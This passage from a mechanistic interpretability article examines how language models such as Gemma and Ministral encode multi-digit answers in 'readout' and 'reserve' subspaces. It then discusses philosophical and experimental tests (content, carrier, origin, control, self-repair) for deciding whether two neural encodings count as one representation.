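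Scaling without a rotation scored less than 1%, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. Distributed alignment search does not fix the order or orientation of the axes inside the subspace it finds, so two runs could find the same subspace with different axes. Some of the fitted rotation may therefore just undo this arbitrary choice. The 53.2% from direct reuse is better evidence because it does not depend on the choice of axes.

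The two encodings are therefore the same, in a limited sense, up to a change of coordinates. A rotation with uniform scaling preserves angles and relative distances, so the numbers have the same relationships in both. But text and images pass through the same later layers, so a component that used only one set of directions would miss much of the signal from the other, as with Othello and its scrambled version, Iago.

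In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in three other models that process images and text. On five tasks, including arithmetic, the components used for the image and text versions of a task overlapped by only 18% on average. But the parts that produced the answer were largely interchangeable between versions, so different components can do similar work.

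### Comparisons with other models

The Fourier waves described in the previous section account for much less of the effect in Gemma than in Llama 3.1 8B. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions in each model's subspace by how closely they align with the waves. The 11 most closely aligned directions recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma and 84% in Llama. The comparison is uneven, because 11 directions are half of Gemma's subspace but more than two-thirds of Llama's. Still, steering along the waves made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama, but in Gemma the rate was about 5%, close to chance.

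The difference may come partly from how the models write numbers. Llama 3 usually writes a number of up to three digits as a single token, so its output layer has to select the whole number at once, while Gemma's selects only one digit. However, the remaining 11 directions in Gemma recovered just 7% of the effect alone, and the full effect required both halves, so Gemma's encoding does not divide neatly into waves and everything else.

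The main result also held in Ministral-3-14B, which, like Gemma, writes numbers digit by digit. The researchers used a 32-dimensional subspace at layer 37 of the model's 40 layers, with nine readout dimensions and 23 reserve dimensions. The swaps were less effective than in Gemma, producing the complete source answer in 30% to 40% of cases.

The same kind of mismatched edit lowered the probability of the readout part's second digit from 0.332 to 0.059 and raised that of the reserve part's second digit from 0.058 to 0.323. It changed the probability of the shared first digit by less than 0.01. The reserve part therefore has a similar role in both models, although neither subspace contains everything that determines the answer.

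### Why the next digit may be available early

It is easier to see why a language model would compute what helps it predict the next token than why it would prepare for later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token because it will be useful at later tokens. In "breadcrumbs", what helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones.

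To separate the two, they trained some transformers so that errors at later tokens could not influence the computations at earlier ones. On an artificial task that required preparation, these networks did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary networks solved it well. The ordinary networks stored the value needed later and the sum needed now along different directions, much as Gemma does with its digits. On natural text, preventing preparation hurt small models only a little but hurt a model with 2.8 billion parameters more.

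Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a computation that is useful at some tokens may also happen at others where it is not needed. In Gemma 2 2B, they found that the features that best predict tokens a few places ahead tend to affect mainly the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text.

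Breadcrumbs could also explain some of the results on sums. For 17 + 35, adding 7 and 5 gives the model both the carry, which it needs now, and the last digit, 2, which it needs next. But Juan and colleagues found a similar arrangement of numbers in the reserve part when the model only had to repeat a number, such as 43. The model does not need the 3 to write the 4, although it may copy the whole number at once.

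Information about a later token can also help a model choose the current one. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found features in Qwen-3 models that represent a planned word such as "accountant" and make the model write "an" instead of "a" before it. The part of Gemma's representation that holds the answer for the next digit has much less influence on the current token.

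### The whole number or the next digit

Juan and colleagues describe the reserve part as a memory that holds the complete answer. The best evidence that it contains more than the next digit is a test on 20 numbers they left out when fitting the rotations. They mapped the reserve part from one condition to another and looked for the closest number, which was correct 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random directions that are also perpendicular to the digit differences.

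An encoding of the last digit alone could not score this high. Twenty random numbers from 0 to 99 have about nine different last digits. Numbers with the same last digit would be indistinguishable, so the best possible score would be about 9/20, or 45%. The reserve part must therefore also contain information about the first digit.

It is less clear whether the model uses this information. Editing the reserve part alone rarely changes the first digit, and in the hybrids the first digit usually follows the readout part. The edits therefore mainly affect the next digit. Because the answers are below 100, only one digit remains after the first, so effects on later digits can't be tested.

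Earlier models that write one digit at a time do not seem to hold all the digits of a three-digit answer from the start. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trained linear probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. The probes were less than 24% accurate on the last digit in every layer, but did notably better on the middle digit.

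The paper proposes that these models look only one digit ahead. This is usually enough to tell whether there is a carry into the first digit, but not when the middle digits add up to 9. In 147 + 255, for example, the middle digits give 4 + 5 = 9, and the first digit of the answer is 4 only because 7 + 5 carries. Both models made more errors on such sums.

They may not follow the rule strictly, however. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so a model that guessed in those cases would get the first digit right about 95% of the time. Gemma-7B scored 97% to 98%, which suggests that it sometimes uses information from the last digit. The paper predicts 97.4% for a model that follows the rule, but only because it treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely.

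Hybrid answers can also arise when the separation is by place in the number rather than between the current digit and the next. Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that it has largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. For 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and the model answered 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, such edits to the units group produced the intended hybrid in 51% of cases.

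In Gemma's two-digit answers, the next digit is always the units digit, so the experiment does not show whether the reserve part holds "the next digit" or "the units". A better test would use two answers that share their first two digits, such as 523 and 527, and swap the reserve part before the model writes the 5. If the final digit changed two steps later, that would mean the reserve part holds more than the next digit. Juan and colleagues caution that their results do not show a subspace dedicated to the second digit.

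### Found in the network or imposed by the method

The sizes of the two parts come from the method. Any 22-dimensional subspace contains at least 22 − 9 = 13 dimensions perpendicular to the nine digit differences, whatever the network does. The reserve part has 13 dimensions in Gemma and 23 in Ministral because the researchers chose subspaces of 22 and 32 dimensions.

The training target also makes some influence on the second digit likely. Distributed alignment search looked for directions that change the complete answer, so it had to find some that affect each digit. The researchers then separated out the directions that overlap with the current output, and the remaining ones unsurprisingly affect the later digit.

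The readout part could also carry other information. The nine digit dimensions account for about 10% of the 22-dimensional subspace, which is 2.2 dimensions' worth of overlap spread across nine readout directions. So on average, only about a quarter of each readout direction's squared length lies within the digit dimensions. The rest could include something about the second digit, but the readout part has little effect on that digit, which suggests that it doesn't carry much.

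A learned subspace can also pass an interchange test without being part of the network's own mechanism. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) checks for this in several ways, such as comparing the subspace with random ones and testing predictions that its training did not target. The mismatched edit tests one such prediction. During training, all 22 dimensions came from the same source, so the readout and reserve parts were not required to have separate effects when they came from different numbers. The network also performs the conversion at layer 45 itself, since the researchers changed nothing at the second step.

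The evidence for the reserve part's exact boundary is weaker. In Ministral, random 23-dimensional subspaces perpendicular to the digit differences identified the right number 72.3% of the time, compared with 93.35% for the reserve part. Information about the number is therefore spread widely outside the readout directions, although the reserve part holds more of it than the random subspaces do.

One could learn the boundary from the network by applying the method of Geiger and colleagues with the two digits as separate variables from the start. If training on the first and second digits produced subspaces close to the readout and reserve parts, that would be good evidence that the division does not depend on how the researchers split the original 22 dimensions.

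## Tests for whether two encodings are one representation

The readout and reserve parts in Gemma both carry information about the same answer. Whether they count as one representation or two depends on the test. Two encodings might count as one because they encode the same value, because they use the same directions or units, because the network computes one from the other (or both from a common source), or because editing one affects the components that read the other. These tests often give different results for the same network.

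### Content and vehicle

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the physical state that carries the content. If a printed timetable and a recorded announcement both give a train's departure time as noon, they have the same content but different vehicles, and someone could change the timetable without changing the announcement. In a neural network, an encoding is a possible vehicle, and the value it encodes is its content.

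In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) treats the vehicle (what does the representing) as the whole pattern of activations that one part of a network produces across a task's inputs. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about that property, the network uses the information for the task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property on some input. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) argues that a state represents something if the two correlate and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task that it has learned or that selection has favoured.

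These accounts are mainly about whether a state represents something, not how many representations there are. Harding's condition on misrepresentation is still useful for counting, because two encodings that can be wrong independently are plausibly two representations. Yetman rejects this condition because a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly would still serve a driver who stays on them, so accuracy and error alone do not explain success and failure. But this objection concerns what makes something a representation, and separate errors could still help to count representations.

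### Same content

Counting by content gives one representation for each variable, however many times the network stores it. This suits many explanations. In an example Yetman takes from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. If the squirrel represents the feeder's location, one explanation covers every route, whereas an explanation in terms of nerve cells would differ from route to route. Similarly, someone who asks whether a network tracks an Othello board may not care how many sets of directions it uses to store the board.

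The rule fails when copies can hold different values. If a network stores the owner of a square twice and one copy is wrong, computations that use that copy make errors while those that use the other do not. Counting the two copies as one representation hides the reason for this difference.

The content of an encoding can also be hard to determine. Harding defines representation relative to a task, so the same activations could represent a property in one task and not in another. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city, not just one journey. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies discuss the philosopher Frances Egan, who treats vehicles as real but takes a pragmatic view of content. On such a view, the number of contents may depend partly on what researchers want to explain.

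### Same carrier

Counting by carrier avoids this problem. Later layers respond to activations regardless of what they stand for, and anyone editing a network has to know which directions or units to change.

However, this rule counts encodings that differ only by a rotation, such as the Othello and Iago boards, as separate representations. It would also count a new representation each time an attention head copied a value to different directions at another token. The count can also depend on how researchers divide the network. Shu split hidden units into four blocks, fixed in advance, and found that each block carried a recognisable trace of the same change to the input. Counting by blocks would give four encodings, but dividing the units into two blocks would give at most two.

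The rule can also count too few representations because, as Harding points out, one vehicle can have several contents. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and the same activations encode both the number of each noun (singular or plural) and the grammatical structure of the sentence. An edit meant to remove number might also disrupt the structure. If BERT then chose the wrong verb form, researchers could wrongly conclude that it had been using number.

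A looser version of the rule groups carriers by how the network processes them. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, counts different internal states as the same vehicle if the network processes them alike. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the medium, meaning all the ways the activations can vary, from the format, which includes only the variations the network's operations respond to. Two patterns that differ only in ways that don't affect those operations would then have the same format. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo similarly distinguish formats by the transformations their vehicles can undergo.

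Mallory notes that attention heads can use the relations between vectors because they compute dot products, an operation that standard recurrent networks lack. Haiku's curve for character counts, for example, suits a comparison that attention heads can make. In a network without attention heads, the same curve might serve only to distinguish one count from another.

### Same origin

Two encodings may agree because the network computes one from the other, or both from a common source. If so, they should also share errors, since a mistake in the source will usually appear in both.

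All encodings in a network depend on the input, so they all have a common source if one looks back far enough. A sensible limit is to count only sources that already encode the variable. Suppose v records whether two symbols match, and two parts of a network compare the symbols separately. Both parts depend on the same symbols, but no earlier state encodes whether they match. A mistake in one comparison would not affect the other, so the two encodings of v are independent.

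Two encodings with a common origin can later differ. The long-range and short-range units in the LSTM both start from the subject's number but encode different values after "The boy near the cars".

### Same control

The fourth rule counts two encodings as one if editing either one also affects the computations that use the other. This is the relevant test for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. For example, anyone who edits a disc in a model's encoding of the board wants every later computation about that disc to change.

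Control can run in only one direction, though. If the network computes q from p, editing p affects the components that read q, but editing q does not affect those that read p. Timing also matters, because editing p after the network has computed q does not change q. Whether two encodings are the same representation should not depend on which one is edited or when.

This rule can also count encodings of different variables as one representation. In Haiku, for example, editing the encoding of the number of characters used on a line can affect the components that read the number of characters left. Control therefore helps count representations only when the encodings being compared are of the same variable.

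### Why a possible conversion proves little

One way to repair the carrier rule is to treat two encodings as the same if some function converts one into the other. Encodings that differ only by a rotation would then count as the same. But if any function is allowed, almost any two encodings would count as the same.

Sutter and colleagues proved a theorem that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that some activation vector at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network solves the task. The first assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a flexible map can calculate any variable that depends on the input. The second means that after a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm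 requires.

If the activations at each of two layers uniquely identify the input, some function converts either layer's activations into the other's, regardless of what later computations use them for.

Sutter and colleagues showed how much the choice of map matters when matching a model to an algorithm. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. The language model Pythia-410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task. With a linear map, the quality of the match followed the model's performance more closely.

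Researchers usually respond by restricting the allowed maps, most often to rotations or other linear maps. But these maps can miss variables that networks store nonlinearly, as the small GRUs do with their onion representations. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. If there is no reason to expect a linear encoding, researchers have to trade off the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

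Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map between them is very complicated. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the nonlinear map failed this test because its accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from its training data.

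An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows that a change of variables can hide the difference between two circuits. Each circuit takes two pairs of symbols and decides whether both pairs match or neither does, where a pair matches if its two symbols are the same. The first circuit computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree. The second computes B₁ and, separately, computes the final answer D from all four symbols, then copies D to the output.

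B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and D agree, so a simple reversible function converts the variables of either circuit into those of the other. But flipping B₁ flips the answer in the first circuit and has no effect in the second, which does not use B₁ to compute its output. To imitate the first circuit's edit in the second, one would have to change B₁ and replace the rule that computes D.

A conversion that only the researcher performs shows that two encodings carry the same information, but not that the network connects them. A better way to decide how many encodings there are is therefore to look for conversions that the network itself performs. These can be nonlinear, so this test doesn't require assuming that every encoding is a direction.

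### A toy network with two readers

Suppose a network reads phrases such as "this dog" and "these dogs". It then has to choose a verb ("is" or "are") and a pronoun ("it" or "they"). It stores two numbers, p and q, which are both +1 for plural phrases and −1 for singular ones. Here are three possible designs:

- In the single encoding, layer 1 sets both p and q from the noun. The verb reader and the pronoun reader both use the sum p + q.
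- In the converted pair, layer 1 sets p from the noun and layer 2 copies p to q. The verb reader uses p, and the pronoun reader uses q.
- In the independent pair, layer 1 sets p from the noun and layer 2 sets q from "this" or "these". The verb reader again uses p, and the pronoun reader uses q.

Each reader acts after layer 2 and selects the plural if its number is positive. On ordinary phrases, all three designs have the same p and q and give the same answers. The table shows what happens when researchers edit each design while it processes "these dogs".

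| Test | Single encoding | Converted pair | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set p to 0 after layer 2 and train a new probe | Probe succeeds using q | Probe succeeds using q | Probe succeeds using q |
| Change the noun to "dog" but keep "these" | Both readers switch | Both readers switch | Only the verb switches |
| Reverse p between layers 1 and 2 | Both readers undecided | Both readers switch | Only the verb switches |
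| Reverse p after layer 2 | Both readers undecided | Only the verb switches | Only the verb switches |
| Block any path from p to q | No change | Pronoun undecided | No change |

Removing one encoding and probing again does not distinguish the three designs. It shows that information about number remains, but not where that information came from or which reader uses it. Removing the direction p + q would not distinguish them either, because a new probe would then fail in all three. The uniqueness test on Othello-GPT has the same weakness.

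Harding adds that after a removal, no plausible probe should be able to recover the variable, not just the one that guided the removal, because the network may read the variable in a way that the first probe missed. Training many probes can approximate this test. Harding discusses another method, which sets random parts of the activations to zero while training a probe, so that the probe learns to use more of the places where the information appears.

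Probing is more informative when the encodings are sometimes wrong. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what one set of activations adds to a baseline. Suppose singular and plural are equally common, and the encodings p and q are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. Given p alone, the uncertainty about the true number is 0.47 bits. Given both, it falls to 0.26 bits, because they are rarely both wrong. Accuracy stays at 90%, so one also has to measure the probe's confidence. If q is instead a copy of p, including its mistakes, adding q does not reduce the uncertainty.

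This test can be misleading when the formats differ. A network might convert a nonlinear encoding into a linear one, and adding the second encoding would then improve a linear probe's accuracy even though it contains no new information.

Editing upstream and checking every reader identifies the independent pair, since only one of its readers follows the noun. But this test does not distinguish a single encoding from a converted pair. It would also miss a fourth design, in which layer 2 sets q from the noun by a separate route, so that both readers follow the noun even though neither p nor q affects the other.

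Reversing p between the layers separates the three designs in the table, but only if researchers know when the network computes q. It does not separate the independent pair from the fourth design, because only the verb switches in both. Separating those two requires the upstream edit.

The edit after layer 2 makes the two encodings disagree, as the 52/57 edit does in Gemma. If each reader then follows a different number, the network has two encodings at that point, whatever their origin. With a single encoding, the readers always change together. Reversing p makes the sum zero, and setting p to −3 makes it −2, so both readers switch to the singular. Finding two kinds of edit that work is much weaker evidence of two encodings, as the onion edits in large GRUs show.

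Finally, researchers can trace the conversion by finding the heads or neurons that read p and write q, then changing only what they receive from p. If q changes while p stays the same for the other components that read it, these heads or neurons perform the conversion.

The two encodings in the converted pair therefore have the same content and origin but separate carriers. Editing p changes q only if the edit is made before layer 2 has finished, and editing q does not change p. This description is more useful than calling them one representation or two, because it lets us predict the result of each edit.

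### Self-repair

Editing one encoding may have no effect because a second is enough to produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this causal overdetermination. According to Yetman, researchers can investigate it by running a network repeatedly on the same input, removing each encoding alone and then both together. If the output changes only when they remove both, either encoding was enough. Yetman sees overdetermination as part of the explanation of the behaviour, not as an obstacle to explaining it.

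However, the same three results can occur when the intact network has only one encoding. Later parts of a network sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. Suppose the verb reader uses p, and a backup component recomputes the number from the noun only when p is missing. Removing p alone has no effect because the backup takes over, and disabling the backup alone has no effect because p is intact, but doing both changes the verb.

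To tell the cases apart, researchers have to check whether the backup already encodes number in an unedited run. If it does, the network holds a second encoding. If it starts to encode number only after the edit, the edit produced the second encoding. Researchers can also remove p while fixing the later components at their values from the unedited run. If this changes the verb, self-repair may have hidden the effect of the first edit.

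Self-repair can also make a single encoding look like two, with one converted into the other. If a later layer partly restores an edited value, as happened in one of the Othello experiments, an early edit and a late edit will have different effects even if the network always writes the value in the same format and to the same directions.

### Edits outside the normal range

The toy network normally sets p to +1 or −1. Setting it to −3, or even to 0, puts the network in a state that no ordinary phrase produces. Readers in real networks are often nonlinear, so their response to such a state may be weak evidence of what they normally do.

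Geiger, Harding and Icard note that interchange interventions use only values that real inputs produce. This keeps each part within its normal range, but the combination may not be normal. In the toy network, p = −1 and q = +1 are both ordinary values, but they never occur together on grammatical phrases. If two encodings always agree, any edit that makes them disagree creates a combination that never normally occurs.

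One solution is to find inputs that make the encodings disagree without an edit. In the independent pair, the ungrammatical phrase "these dog" does this, though it may be unusual in other ways. The LSTM is a better case because its two kinds of unit can disagree in an ordinary sentence.

Harding suggests further checks. Researchers can train probes for other properties and confirm that the edit hardly changes the probes' predictions. They can compare the edit with random changes of the same size. They can also check that the output changes as expected. If the edit removes the subject's number, a model that gave "is" a much higher probability than "are" should now give the two similar probabilities. If "was" becomes the most likely word instead, the edit has probably damaged something else.

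### One encoding read with different weights or signs

Two readers can respond in opposite ways to the same encoding. Suppose one reader adds 2p to the score for "are" and another subtracts the same p from the score for "it". Changing p from +1 to −1 then lowers the score for "are" by 4 and raises the score for "it" by 2.

Shu calls this signed readout. The image experiment described earlier also included a second group of units. The table shows, in hundred-thousandths of a logit, how weakening each group's response changed the background's average effect on the two class comparisons.

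| Group weakened | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First group | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Second group | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Whether each group strengthens or weakens the influence of the background depends on which comparison the network makes. Shu found that in the language model Qwen2.5, presenting the prompt differently could reverse the average effect of an edit, even when the edit, the weights and the two possible answers stayed the same.

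The crossed pattern in the table could come from two encodings, one in each group, or from a single encoding that both groups carry and the two comparisons weight differently. A mismatched edit could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give the first group its activations from an image with one background and the second group its activations from an image with another, then check which group each comparison follows. Shu changed the strength of each group's response but did not make the groups represent different backgrounds.

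Whether two encodings are one representation can be a matter of degree. Suppose one reader uses p + q and the other uses p + q/2. Changing p from +1 to −1 while q stays at +1 gives 0 for the first reader and −0.5 for the second. The readers get different values, but both use p and q. Here, the weights on p and q describe the network better than a count of representations does.

### One world model or many heuristics

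The number of encodings seems relevant to whether a network has a single model of the world or a collection of heuristics. It would look like a world model if every part of the network used the same encoding of the board, and more like heuristics if each part computed what it needed from separate cues.

Yetman argues that behaviour alone is not enough to decide between them. In one example, Maha drives to her children's school from a new starting point. She may have a map, but she could also have tried every route, or she might habitually turn right and happen to live in a town where this works. In a real case, the language model BERT tended to judge that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This rule worked on common test sets but failed on a set designed to make it misleading. How robust a behaviour seems therefore depends on how researchers test it.

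The number of encodings also does not show whether a network has one representation. A network could convert one encoding of the board into several formats, each for a different computation, and still have one model of the board, because all the formats would depend on the same source. Conversely, two encodings in the same format might come from unrelated clues that happened to agree throughout training. The network could then produce inconsistent outputs in a new situation, as the toy network with two independent encodings does when it is given "these dog" and outputs the singular "is" but later the plural "they".

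Where the encodings come from and what they control are better evidence. If a network has one world model, changing a variable at its source should consistently change every behaviour that depends on it. The Othello edits partly meet this standard, since flipping one disc made nearly all the predicted moves consistent with the new board. The components that predict different moves therefore seem to share an encoding of the disc.

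Many of the network's neurons follow local rules, and a shared encoding of the board does not imply that the network computes the board by one general procedure. A network can use some heuristics to build the encoding and others to read it, so evidence for heuristics is compatible with evidence for a shared encoding.

Othello-GPT also has only one task. A stronger test would use a language model that has read a story about an object in a room. Researchers could edit the encoding of the object's location, then ask where the object is, what is next to it and who can reach it. If all the answers changed to fit the new location, this would be good evidence that they depend on a shared model of the room. If only the first answer changed, the others would probably depend on separate encodings, or on the original text, which the language model can still read.
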